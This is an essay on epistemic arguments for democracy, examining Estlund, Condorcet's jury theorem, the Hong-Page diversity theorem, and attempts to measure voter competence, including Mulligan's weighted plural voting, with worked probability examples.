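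Estlund imagines an ideal discussion in which people tend to recognise good reasons. He does not think real politics could or should copy this discussion, but he expects real citizens to have some of the same ability. This premise does not specify which reasons are good. If conscription is unjust because of what it does to the young, the arguments that show this should persuade people more often than the opposing arguments, and if conscription is just, the reverse should hold. Anyone who writes a pamphlet to convince strangers seems to assume something like this. Still, the libertarian could accept the premise as a general rule but deny it for taxation, where he thinks arguments for spending other people's money easily persuade people.

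It may also help if voters are all trying to answer the same question. Estlund compares scientists, who all want to know which theory is true, with business owners, each of whom wants to know what will maximise her own profit. If voters ask what the country ought to do, one person's discovery can help others answer. If each asks only what would suit him, the majority may neglect everyone else's interests. But astrologers also share questions, so a shared question does not guarantee good answers.

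A large group also knows more than any one of its members. Estlund takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it to defend markets. On conscription, an officer knows how long it takes to train a recruit, a farmer knows how a son's absence would affect the harvest, and a former conscript knows what barracks life is like. Estlund argues that more minds will tend to bring more relevant considerations into a discussion, just as students do better on a test when they work together. The argument is most convincing for matters of fact. When the question is what a state may demand of the young, more people will bring both more good arguments and more bad ones, and the group gains only if its members can tell them apart.

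Even if discussion gives citizens better reasons for their beliefs, it may not make those beliefs more likely to be true. Siscoe (2023), in *Epistemic Democracy and the Truth Connection*, argues that defences like Estlund's and Landemore's need a link between justification and truth that epistemologists have not managed to establish. He gives the example of a person whose experiences are just like ours but are produced by a deceiving demon. Her beliefs seem as well justified as ours, yet they are mostly false. Siscoe does not regard such difficulties as decisive. The example shows that justified beliefs need not be mostly true in every possible world, but a defender of democracy only needs them to tend to be true in this one. Most people will grant that justified beliefs about the physical world tend to be true, but whether good reasoning leads to the truth about justice is closer to what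 is in dispute.

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann, both epistemic democrats, think it is hard to see how people in general could be worse than random. They are right about ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about an issue should do about as well as a coin toss. But Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, replies that people's political convictions are connected, so a prejudice such as racism or sexism can distort many judgements at once and may make a voter do worse than a coin toss on a range of issues. Adding more voters with the same prejudice does not help, because the jury theorem implies that the majority in a larger group is more likely to be right if its members are better than random, and more likely to be wrong if they are worse.

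Voters might instead be like the person who wrote the test, who does well because she decided the answers. Fuerstein finds such a view in the philosopher John Dewey. He reads Dewey as saying that a political decision is right if citizens across society would remain satisfied with it after living under it and reflecting on it with good information. Experts cannot work this out alone, because they do not know what life is like for everyone else. Fuerstein's example is same-sex marriage in the United States. Americans opposed it by 60 per cent to 31 in 2004 and supported it by 61 per cent to 31 in 2019, after many had seen it in practice. He takes this lasting change in attitudes as evidence that it was the right policy.

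If the right answer is the one that would satisfy the public after informed experience, that would explain why democracies tend to find right answers. But the explanation depends on a view of what makes an answer right, and someone who believes that God ordained marriage for a man and a woman will not accept that view. Voters also aren't quite like someone who wrote the test, because the right answer depends on what they would think after informed experience, which may differ from what they think now. If Fuerstein is right about same-sex marriage, most Americans were wrong about it in 2004.

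Schamberger suspects that epistemic democrats say little about what makes decisions right because any answer would cause them trouble. If there are moral facts that do not depend on what people think, he doubts that voters are on average more than 50% likely to identify the right option. If rightness depends on a society's conventions or on its majority, he thinks voters cannot be expected to be both competent and sincere. He directs this dilemma only at theories based on the jury theorem, so it does not refute Estlund, who relies on discussion. But Estlund faces a similar difficulty, because any reason to expect citizens to recognise justice depends partly on what justice is, which a formal argument is supposed to leave open.

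A good record on questions with checkable answers would avoid some of this difficulty, because it could show that voters are reliable without our having to explain why. If voters had repeatedly judged correctly whether a volunteer army would attract enough recruits, we would have some reason to trust them on the next question about recruitment. Williams doubts that this would be a reason to trust them about justice, since experts who agree on the facts often still disagree about values. He has the same doubt about epistocrats.

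## Do models of voting and deliberation supply the argument?

Even without a record of right answers, mathematics might give us a reason to trust voters. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, a majority is far more reliable than the people who belong to it. His jury theorem, as writers now call it, is about a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It has two premises:

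1. Competence: every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct option, and *p* is greater than 0.5.
2. Independence: learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is.

If both premises are true, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, and its reliability approaches 1. For an odd number *n* of voters,

P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *h*) *p*ʰ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over every *h* greater than *n*/2,

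where *h* is the number of voters who are right and C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* people out of *n*.

If three voters each have a competence of 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. With 11 such voters, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent.

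Estlund explains the result by comparing voters to weighted coins. If a coin has a 51 per cent chance of landing heads, ten tosses may easily give mostly tails. In a million tosses the share of heads will be very close to 51 per cent, and therefore almost certainly above half. With a competence of 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. (Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, give 99.97 per cent for 10,000 voters, but the formula yields about 97.7.)

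One can do these calculations without knowing which option is correct. A libertarian and a follower of Rawls will get the same results, so the theorem looks like the formal argument that epistemic democrats want.

### Are voters better than a coin?

If voters are worse than chance, like the prejudiced voters in Schamberger's objection, the same mathematics counts against democracy. If competence is 0.4, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time among 11 voters, and only 2 per cent among 101. The theorem therefore supports democracy only if *p* is above one half, and that is a claim about how voters' beliefs relate to the right answers. The result of a vote does not settle whether that claim is true. As Goodin and Estlund point out, if a large electorate splits 60 to 40, the theorem's premises imply that competence is about 0.6 or about 0.4, depending on which side is right.

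Estlund thinks the theorem is no use to epistemic democrats because we cannot safely assume that people do even slightly better than chance. He considers the many issues on which Democrats and Republicans in the United States Congress vote against each other. Whenever one party is right, the other is wrong, so if one has a competence of 0.6 on these issues, the other has 0.4. At least one group of well-informed, full-time politicians therefore does no better than chance. If bias or error can do this to either party, it could do it to the average member of Congress too.

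He also doubts that "better than chance" is as modest an assumption as it sounds. Suppose several blind men have each touched one part of an elephant, and someone asks them whether the animal is an elephant. A coin toss would give the right answer half the time. A man who has felt only a leg would sensibly say no, since that answer would be right if the animal were a hippo, rhino, mule or horse. If all the men say no, they do worse than the coin toss, although none of them has reasoned badly.

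Estlund calls this the disjunction problem, because one option on a ballot is often several options joined by "or". A vote against conscription might be a vote for better-paid volunteers, for a military alliance or for a smaller army. A random choice would be right a quarter of the time if the ballot listed these three separately beside conscription, but half the time if it merged them into a single "no". Voters learn nothing from the merger, so it doesn't justify assuming that their competence has doubled.

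Christian List and Robert Goodin have extended the theorem to more than two options. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the correct one becomes ever more likely to win as the electorate grows, though the increase can be slow. Estlund considers three options, where each voter chooses the correct one with probability 0.34 and each of the others with probability 0.33. He reports that the correct option wins about 41 per cent of the time among 301 voters and still only 49 per cent among 1,001.

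### What should the losing side believe?

Anyone who thinks that votes track the truth has some reason to revise her view when she is outvoted. If she accepts the theorem's premises, that reason can be overwhelming. Suppose 1,000 citizens vote on conscription and approve it by 550 to 450. How much should the result change the mind of someone in the minority who considers conscription unjust?

If conscription is right, each of the others votes for it with probability *p*. If it is wrong, each votes for it with probability 1 − *p*. A vote in favour is therefore *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely in the first case as in the second, and by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that conscription is right by this amount. A vote against divides the odds by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel out, so only the margin *m*, the difference between the two totals, matters:

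new odds = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ

With *p* = 0.51 and a margin of 100, the factor is about 55. If she began by thinking that the odds were 10 to 1 against conscription being right, she should now think that they are about 5.5 to 1 in favour. (Her own vote is one of the 1,000, but leaving it out makes almost no difference.)

List (2004) derived this result in a general form in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. Condorcet had a version of it, but left out the odds a person starts with. The result can seem strange. In List's example, a jury of 12 that votes unanimously to convict gives weaker evidence of guilt than a jury of 1,000 that votes 507 to 493, because the first margin is 12 and the second is 14.

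The effect becomes absurd in a national vote. If ten million people vote and 51 per cent support conscription, the margin is 200,000. With *p* = 0.51, the factor has more than 3,400 digits, and nobody could reasonably continue to disagree with the majority. Goodin (2002), in *The Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, calls this a jarring result for democratic theory. He writes that if voters treat one another's votes as evidence, even fairly small majorities should be compelling and "opposition ought rationally to vanish".

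Opposition continues after elections, and much of it seems reasonable. This makes the jury theorem awkward for an epistemic democrat who began from reasonable disagreement. A citizen who accepts the theorem's premises has to give up her view when she loses the vote, so if she can reasonably keep her view, she can reasonably reject a premise. Ingham (2012), in *Instrumental Justifications of Popular Rule*, argued that epistemic arguments "sit uncomfortably" with the nature of political disagreements. The margin formula shows how serious this conflict is for the jury theorem.

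Perhaps she could accept the premises but set *p* very close to one half. To bring the factor back down to 55 in the national vote, *p* would have to be about 0.500005. But a majority of ten million voters with that competence is right only about 51 per cent of the time, so the theorem no longer gives much reason to prefer a vote to a coin toss. The figure is also not believable, because ten million independent voters with that competence would almost never split as unevenly as 51 to 49.

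She has a better case against the assumption that votes are independent. People who never discuss politics with each other may still read the same newspaper. Suppose the 1,000 citizens are really twenty blocs of 50, and each bloc takes its opinion from one source. A vote of 550 to 450 is then eleven sources against nine. The margin is 2, and with *p* = 0.51 the factor falls from 55 to about 1.08, so she can keep her view almost unchanged. But the majority is also much less reliable. With 21 equal blocs it would be right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for 1,001 independent voters.

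The formula also assumes that voters are equally good at recognising a right policy and a wrong one. List shows that if they are not, the margin alone does not determine how strong the evidence is. Suppose voters tend to trust the government. If conscription is right, each supports it with probability 0.6, and if it is wrong, each opposes it with probability 0.51. They are better than chance in both cases, so the jury theorem still applies. Now 540 of the 1,000 vote in favour. The expected number of votes in favour is about 600 if conscription is right and about 490 if it is wrong. The actual result is closer to the second figure and multiplies the odds against conscription being right by about 11, so a majority of 80 is a good reason to think that the majority is wrong.

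Our citizen may also be unsure what *p* is. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, by Romeijn and Atkinson, shows that the strength of the evidence then depends on the size of the jury as well as on the margin. In the extreme case, she considers competences of 0.6 and 0.4 equally likely, and the vote gives her no reason to change her view in either direction. A dissenter can then keep her view, but the vote also gives her no reason to expect the majority to be right.

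Or she may think she knows more than other people. *A Note on the Epistemology of Disagreement and Politics* (2016) argues that American voters differ so much in knowledge and rationality that they should not regard one another as equally good judges. If so, a well-informed dissenter need not defer to the majority. But Estlund wants to keep such comparisons between citizens out of political justification, and an epistocrat could use them to argue that votes should not count equally.

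Goodin answers in *Rationalizing Persisting Opposition* that majorities have epistemic power over shared facts but lack authority over evaluations. On this view, the 450 should defer about how many volunteers would enlist, but not about what a state may demand of the young. This explains their continued opposition well, but it means the theorem can no longer serve as an argument about justice, where the two camps most needed an argument that did not take sides.

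### Large groups that can be wrong

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann think the theorem is too strong and have tried to repair it. In their handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems* (2016), they argue that the theorem's two premises are hard to justify together.

Suppose all voters have read the same intelligence report on the neighbouring army. If the report is accurate, most voters are likely to judge the threat correctly, and if it is forged, most are likely to judge it wrongly. Learning that one voter is right therefore makes it more likely that the others are right, so their judgments are not independent, even if they have never met. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry lists other influences of this kind, including a shared language, shared hypotheses, and noise or heat in the room where people decide.

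The standard remedy is to consider only cases with the same shared influences. Among voters who have all read a particular forged report, whether one sees through it may have no bearing on whether another does. That restores independence, but now the competence premise has to hold for every report, including the forged one, and people who rely on a forgery are probably wrong more often than right. Independence is plausible only if one holds many circumstances fixed, while competence is plausible only as an average over those circumstances. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a "fundamental tension" and think it affects nearly all real decisions, though it isn't a logical contradiction.

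Their solution, first published in *Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (2013), keeps the remedy for independence and weakens the competence premise. Voters may be worse than chance on some issues, as long as their competence is above 0.5 by any given amount at least as often as it is below 0.5 by that amount. For example, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as one of 0.4. Under these premises, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability does not usually approach 1.

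Suppose the evidence is sound on 80 per cent of issues, where each voter has a competence of 0.6, and misleading on the other 20 per cent, where each has a competence of 0.4. A single voter is right 56 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 is right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 79 per cent. The figure never exceeds 80 per cent, however many people vote, because a very large group is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it misleads.

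The repaired theorem also gives dissenters much less reason to defer to the majority, though Dietrich and Spiekermann do not present it for this purpose. Assume that misleading evidence is equally likely whether conscription is right or wrong. Then even a landslide can multiply the odds that it is right by no more than 0.8/0.2 = 4. The citizen who began at 10 to 1 against should move to 2.5 to 1 against, and can go on campaigning in good conscience. Someone who began at only 2 to 1 against should change sides. A vote still has some authority over people with weak opinions, but the theorem no longer implies that every reasonable person must join the majority.

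This removes the most implausible part of the conflict. But the new premise is still a claim about how voters' beliefs relate to the right answers, and the libertarian, who makes an exception for taxation, can count taxation among the misleading issues. The premise also guarantees little. It would still hold if sound and misleading issues were equally common, and a majority of any size would then be right exactly half the time.

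The theorem also assumes that all voters are equally competent. If they are not, adding voters can make the majority less likely to be right. Three people who are each right 90 per cent of the time will reach the right decision by majority about 97 per cent of the time. If two people who are right only half the time join them, the figure falls to about 92 per cent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, differences in competence are the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. One possible reply is that nobody can reliably tell who the less competent voters are. This resembles Estlund's reply to epistocracy, and it does not follow from the mathematics.

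In the repaired theorem, adding voters to a very large electorate improves it almost not at all, so the way to improve it is to improve the information its members share. Education and public discussion therefore have a role that they lack in Condorcet's version, where discussion looks dangerous because it makes people think alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that discussion creates shared evidence, which their independence premise already allows for, and that ideally it also makes each voter more competent.

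### What discussion adds

Estlund thinks democracy gets whatever reliability it has from discussion, not from counting votes. A vote on whether the animal was an elephant would not have helped the blind men, because they would all have voted no. Telling each man how the others had voted would only have made him more confident of the mistake. But if one describes a trunk, another a tusk and a third a leg like a tree, they may well work out what the animal is. The jury theorem doesn't capture this benefit of discussion, since it applies in exactly the same way to coins, which can't discuss anything.

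In Estlund's ideal discussion, which he calls the "model deliberation", everyone whose interests are at stake is present or has an effective spokesperson. All have the same chance to speak, for as long as they like, and nobody needs to fear reprisals. People say only what they think will help others appreciate the reasons for some view, and they give every speaker equal attention. They look for the best case for positions that none of them holds, and they tend to recognise good reasons.

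None of these conditions favours either side on conscription. Most of them remove something that could distort a discussion, such as money, fear or impatience, but the last is the competence premise again, applied to reasons instead of votes. If bad arguments moved people more easily than good ones did, unlimited time and equal attention would only help the bad arguments spread. Estlund also says he selects the conditions by asking what would make it plausible that such a discussion tends to reach morally right decisions. The model therefore spells out what someone who believes discussion is reliable would have to accept, and can't be independent evidence for that belief.

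Critics of deliberation cite studies in which groups become more extreme or suppress dissent. Estlund replies that these results may not apply to his model, because no study could have met its conditions. He is right, but for the same reason no study could support the model, and actual citizens never meet the conditions either. He still needs to show that real politics can reach roughly the same conclusions as deliberation under those conditions.

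Copying the model more closely would not always help. Suppose arms manufacturers own most of the newspapers and use them to campaign for conscription. If opponents respond only with calm letters to the editor, they behave as they would in the model, but the discussion remains lopsided. A noisy demonstration that disrupts a minister's speech departs further from the model, but may bring the outcome closer to the one the model would have produced. Estlund uses the model to identify such distortions and look for ways to offset them. But to know that a protest had corrected a distortion rather than added another, we would need some idea of what people would have concluded in an undistorted discussion. Both camps can see that newspaper ownership is unequal, but they will find it harder to agree on how far this has shifted opinion, and each will be tempted to judge by whether opinion has moved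 away from its own view.

Even if discussion works as Estlund hopes, it does not clearly support giving everyone a vote. He considers a "regency", a small group of rulers chosen at random so that nobody has to claim superior wisdom. His point that more minds bring more considerations counts against a small regency, but a country could let everyone join the discussion and then have only a few hundred randomly selected citizens vote. He concedes this, and says he sees nothing particularly contrary to the moral spirit of democracy in such an arrangement, if it had practical advantages.

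The elephant is also an easy case. The blind men disagree about what is in front of them, but they all know what an elephant is like, so their observations fit together once shared. If one citizen thinks no state may conscript anyone and another thinks safety comes first, no further observation will reconcile these beliefs.

### Can diverse groups beat able ones?

In her book *Democratic Reason*, Landemore makes a more ambitious argument for including everyone. Siscoe reports that she thinks democracies choose better policies than dictatorships, oligarchies or epistocracies because of their cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see a problem and look for solutions. Nobody knows in advance which of these differences will be useful, so the simplest way to get enough of them is to include as many people as possible. For mathematical support, she uses a theorem from Lu Hong and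 Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

In their model, people try to find the best of several options, each with a score. A person starts with one option, looks for better ones in her own way, and stops when she can't find any. The others then try to improve on her result, and the group stops when nobody can. A person's ability is her average final score across all possible starting points.

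Suppose the town in Landemore's example of muggings on a bridge has four plans. Plans A, B, C and D would prevent 10, 20, 30 and 40 muggings a year, respectively. The plans and the three residents below are invented, but they satisfy the theorem's conditions.

| Starting plan | Ann stops at | Ben stops at | Cara stops at | Ben and Cara together stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10) | D | A | C | D |
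| B (20) | D | B | C | D |
| C (30) | C | D | C | D |
| D (40) | D | D | D | D |
| Average score | 37.5 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 40 |

Ann is the best individual problem-solver, but a committee of two people who think exactly like her still scores 37.5 because both get stuck at plan C. Ben and Cara are each worse than Ann, yet together they always reach the best plan, because Cara can get from A or B to C and Ben can get from C to D.

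Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that nobody can find the best option from every starting point, that any other option can be improved on by somebody, and that one type of problem-solver is better than all the rest. If we draw a very large pool of people at random from such a population, a group of the best individuals in the pool will all be of the same type. A random group of the same size, if it is large enough, will contain all the types needed to keep improving, so it will do better. In Hong and Page's computer simulations, random groups also did slightly better on average than groups of the highest individual scorers.

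The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it, because it allows two options to have the same score, and a group could then move back and forth between them without ever reaching the best one. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial. It assumes that somebody can improve on any option short of the best, so a group that includes everybody must reach the best. It also compares this group with what are in effect copies of a single person, who all get stuck in the same places. Thompson argued that the random groups in the simulations succeeded because of their randomness, not their diversity.

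Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the diversity of the random groups does explain their success. Hong and Page had assigned scores to options at random, so an option's score gave no information about its neighbours' scores. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues made the scores vary more smoothly, so that skill on one problem carried over to another, and found that groups of the best individuals could then beat the random ones.

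Even a trivial theorem can be a useful reminder that a committee of identical experts will share the same blind spots. But Thompson's criticism strengthens Fuerstein's objection about smaller groups that are varied but better qualified. An epistocrat can appoint a council of experts who think differently from one another, and the theorem does not show that the whole public would do better than such a council.

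The theorem also has a competence premise, which is stricter than Condorcet's. Condorcet's voters only have to be right more often than wrong, but Hong and Page's problem-solvers must never mistake a worse option for a better one. Ben, for example, often fails to find a better plan, but he never exchanges a plan for a worse one.

They can avoid this mistake because they all use the same scores. The theorem is formal in the sense that it does not specify what the scores measure, which could be muggings prevented, lives saved or the demands of justice. But everyone must rank the options in the same way, and for the group to find the right policy, this shared ranking must be correct. If a town's residents all ignored what a plan did to a despised minority, they would search just as efficiently but settle on the top plan in a bad ranking.

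Now suppose that plan D prevents the most muggings by filming everyone who crosses the bridge. Ben still thinks it is the best plan. Cara thinks constant surveillance wrongs the people who cross, and she ranks C above D. Whenever Ben moves the town from C to D, Cara moves it back. They agree about how many muggings each plan would prevent, so adding people who are good at finding ways to prevent muggings will not settle which plan the town should stop at.

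## Can voters' competence be measured without knowing the right answers?

The jury theorem counts in favour of democracy only if voters do better than chance, so anyone who relies on it has to show that they do. In a 1993 chapter, *Making Truth Safe for Democracy*, Estlund granted that voters might be good enough for large majorities to be almost infallible about the common good. But he wrote that this seems "impossible to establish publicly without independent access to the truth", meaning a way of knowing the right answers that does not rely on the procedure being assessed. Establishing something publicly means showing it in a way that no reasonable person could deny.

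Estlund compares politicians with car mechanics. If one mechanic gets a car to run smoothly and another fails, the owner knows whom to trust next time, because everyone agrees that cars should run smoothly. Politicians have skills too, such as lowering taxes or building friendly relations with a rival country. But political expertise includes knowing whether to do these things, and citizens disagree about that.

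Still, nobody disputes what ballots show about who agreed with whom, and how often. Several writers have tried to use this to work out how competent the voters are.

### What agreement can reveal

Suppose Dora, Emil and Finn vote on hundreds of yes-or-no questions. Each has a fixed competence *p* and is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no, and their votes are independent. Two voters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

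P(agree) = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

This becomes simpler if *a* = 2*p* − 1 measures how far a voter is from guessing. It is 0 for someone who tosses a coin, 1 for someone who is always right and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Then:

P(agree) = (1 + *a*₁*a*₂)/2

If either of two voters is guessing on yes-or-no questions, they agree half the time. If they agree more often than that, either both are usually right or both are usually wrong.

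Suppose Dora and Emil agree on 62 per cent of the questions, Dora and Finn on 56 per cent, and Emil and Finn on 54 per cent. The products of their *a* values are then 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. One pair is not enough to work out anyone's competence, since 0.24 could be 0.6 × 0.4 or 0.8 × 0.3. With three pairs, multiplying the two products that involve Dora and dividing by the third gives the square of her *a* value: 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36. Her *a* is therefore 0.6 or −0.6. If it is 0.6, the competences of Dora, Emil and Finn are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6; if it is −0.6, they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

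Collecting more votes will not settle whether voters tend to be right or wrong. If we reverse the right answer to every question and replace each voter's probability *p* of being right with 1 − *p*, any voting record is exactly as probable as before. We could distinguish the two possibilities if we knew, for example, that "yes" was the right answer to 70 per cent of the questions, but that is already knowledge about the right answers.

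If we assume independence, we can also miss a third possibility. Suppose the three voters know nothing about the questions but read the same newspaper, which is right half the time. Dora follows its advice with probability 0.8, Emil with probability 0.7 and Finn with probability 0.6. They will agree exactly as often as before.

| What the voters' shared leaning follows | Dora | Emil | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
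| The right answers | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The wrong answers | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A newspaper that is right half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agreement rates therefore measure how closely people follow something they share. Calling this competence requires the further premise that what they share is a leaning towards the truth. Estlund raised a similar problem in a note to his 1993 chapter. We can estimate a person's competence by comparing her answers with those of a reliable majority, but we must first know that the majority is reliable.

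### What the size of a majority can show

Vote totals alone leave the same ambiguity, since a 70 to 30 split could mean a competence of about 0.7 or about 0.3. Goodin and Estlund consider choosing between the two by a principle of charity, which presumes that people are more often right than wrong unless there is a special reason to think otherwise. A charitable observer will find it hard to believe that voters are right only 30 per cent of the time. After a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, the choice is between 0.501 and 0.499, and she can easily believe the lower figure. She will therefore trust a landslide more than a narrow win, as most people do.

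Goodin and Estlund leave open whether anyone should be charitable in this way. Williams objects that it is no more plausible to presume that laypeople are competent in politics than in computer science or mechanical engineering. The comparison shows that people may be ignorant, but ignorance alone would leave them with about a 0.5 chance of being right. The more serious worry is that they may do worse than chance, and Estlund explained in 1993 how this can happen. People answer political questions using methods, principles and past experience. These allow them to do better than a coin flip, but they will do worse if the methods are bad or the experience is misleading.

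Even Goodin and Estlund do not always infer voters' competence from the margin of a vote. In 1964 the United States Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which allowed President Johnson to use military force in Southeast Asia, by about 98 per cent to 2. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that senators were 98 per cent likely to be right about such a matter, and just as incredible that they were only 2 per cent likely to be right. They think the best explanation is that the senators did not judge independently, because they all relied on Johnson's fabrications. In another of their examples, an electorate that is 90 per cent white and 10 per cent black splits 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue. One would want to rule out that these voters had simply voted by race before concluding that they were 90 per cent accurate.

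These suspicions are sensible, but they depend on how hard we think the question was. If 98 per cent of a legislature voted against bringing back slavery, most people would think the answer was obvious, not that somebody had deceived the members. The 98 per cent figure is not enough to make the Tonkin vote suspicious without the historical record of Johnson's fabrications. Williams adds that even when the method reveals some dependence among voters, it cannot show whether there was enough to change the result.

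Romeijn and Atkinson (2011), in *Learning juror competence*, develop the idea that observers can learn how competent jurors are from how they vote. In an earlier version, they compare two juries in a murder trial, one that convicts by 10 votes to 0 and one that convicts by 56 to 44. If all the jurors had the same known competence, the larger jury's verdict would be stronger evidence of guilt, because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. But the votes also suggest that the case seemed clear to the smaller jury and hard to the larger one. Romeijn and Atkinson start with even odds on guilt, treat every competence between 0.5 and 1 as equally likely, and use the vote to update their estimates of both guilt and competence. The resulting probability of guilt is 0.9995 for the smaller jury's verdict and 0.8839 for the larger jury's.

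They give no probability to competences below 0.5, and the calculation depends on this. If an observer treats every competence from 0 to 1 as equally likely, even the unanimous verdict leaves the probability of guilt at 0.5. If she is instead 90 per cent sure that the jurors are better than chance, and has no view about how much better or worse they might be, the verdict makes her about 90 per cent sure that the man is guilty. Even a unanimous jury of a million could not make her surer. She can learn from a vote how far the jurors' competence is from 0.5, but her confidence that it is above 0.5 has to come from somewhere else.

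### Mulligan's procedure

In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, the epistocrat Thomas Mulligan proposes giving every citizen a vote weighted by competence. He claims that a government can determine each citizen's competence precisely without any objective standard of correctness.

His reason for weighting votes comes from a result in decision theory, which he explains with a medical example. A patient has to choose between two treatments, one of which will save his life. Four interns each have a 60 per cent chance of picking it, and a specialist has a 75 per cent chance. If the patient follows the majority of the five, he survives with probability 0.734. Following the specialist alone raises this to 0.75. The best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with her, which raises it to 0.763. In general, when voters are independent, the best rule gives a voter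 who is right with probability *p* a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.405 for an intern and 1.099 for the specialist, and chooses the option with the greater total weight.

To use this rule in politics, the government needs a value of *p* for each citizen. Mulligan takes the method for finding it, called Q, from work by Eyal Baharad and colleagues. He introduces it with a voter named Smith. If Smith votes for one candidate and 120 million people vote for the other, we have reason to doubt Smith's judgement. If Smith is on the losing side of an almost even split, we don't. Q applies this thought to everyone at once:

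1. Give each voter a provisional competence, such as 0.6.
2. Use these figures and the voting records to calculate how probable it is that each option in each past election was the right one.
3. Find the competences that would make the voting records most likely, given those probabilities.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new competences until they stop changing.

Mulligan tests Q on seven imaginary voters with competences of 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9. He simulates their votes in 11 elections, and majority rule chooses the right option in only six. Q is not given the right options and starts with an estimate of 0.6 for every voter. Its final estimates are 0.36 and 0.18 for the two weakest voters, 0.45 and 0.63 for the two who guess, 0.72 and 0.81 for the two with a competence of 0.75, and 0.99 for the seventh voter. When he weights the votes by these estimates,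 the right option wins all 11 elections.

This is impressive, but it happened because Q ended up using the seventh voter's ballots as the answer key. That voter, the most competent one, happened to choose correctly every time. Each of the other estimates is, apart from rounding, the share of elections in which that voter agreed with the seventh. The fourth voter, for instance, agreed with the seventh in 7 of 11 elections, or about 0.63.

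If we start everyone at 0.4 instead, the steps are the same except that right and wrong are swapped, so Q ends with 0.64, 0.82, 0.55, 0.37, 0.28, 0.19 and 0.01. These figures fit the voting records exactly as well as the first set, but anyone who used them to weight the votes would choose the wrong option in all 11 elections.

Mulligan excludes this second solution by openly assuming that an option everyone voted for would be more likely right than wrong. He calls this assumption weak, writing that if 130 million Americans all chose one candidate and this did not make the choice more likely to be right, there would be no hope of good decisions in politics. But if that many people vote independently, a unanimous vote is practically certain to be right when each voter is right with probability 0.501, and practically certain to be wrong when that probability is 0.499. Mulligan is therefore in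 effect assuming that voters are on the whole more likely to be right than wrong, which Estlund thought nobody could establish publicly.

It is also dangerous when votes are not independent. Suppose a country votes many times on racially charged issues, and its white majority always votes one way and its black minority the other. Q would treat the majority's votes as the correct answers and conclude that black citizens were almost always wrong. Mulligan describes his system as one in which every citizen has at least one vote, but his formula gives a negative weight to anyone whose competence is below 0.5, so black citizens' votes would count against the options they chose. In his own example, this happens to the second of the seven voters.

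He does discuss some of these problems. He says Q would be useless in a dictatorship, where citizens vote out of fear or because the government has brainwashed them, and he points out that mathematicians have extended the jury theorem to some cases in which votes are not independent. He treats competence as a voter's chance of being right in any given election, though Goodin and Estlund infer from varying margins of victory that voters are better at some subjects than at others. He also admits that he has no idea whether his system would produce better results than equal votes, and thinks only trial and error could settle this. But judging whether the trial had succeeded would require a standard of correctness.

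### Economists and the public

Most epistocrats would rather test what citizens know. Mulligan cites an estimate that three quarters of Americans either know almost nothing about public policy or are systematically misinformed. In Britain, fewer than a quarter of people can name their Member of Parliament.

Ignorance alone might do little harm. If 90 per cent of voters guess at random, about half of them will choose each side, and the informed 10 per cent will decide the result. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters' mistakes do not cancel out like this, because too many of them point in the same direction. His main evidence was a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 people with doctorates in economics the same questions about the economy. For example, it asked whether foreign aid, immigration or companies sending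 jobs abroad were a major reason, a minor reason or no reason why the economy was not doing better. The public blamed these things much more than the economists did. If the public's answers had differed from the economists' only at random, the two groups' average answers would have been similar.

Economists might approve of free trade because they are well paid and have secure jobs, or because of their politics. Caplan therefore used the survey's data on factors such as income, job security and ideology to estimate what the public would believe if it had an economist's training but was otherwise unchanged. Most of the gap remained, and he concluded that the public was making systematic mistakes.

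His method shows that two groups disagree and makes some explanations of their disagreement less likely, but it does not show that the economists are right. People who have taken the same courses might share a mistake, and adjusting for income would not reveal it. Counting the gap as the public's error requires a further reason to trust economics, such as its success in predicting events that both groups can observe.

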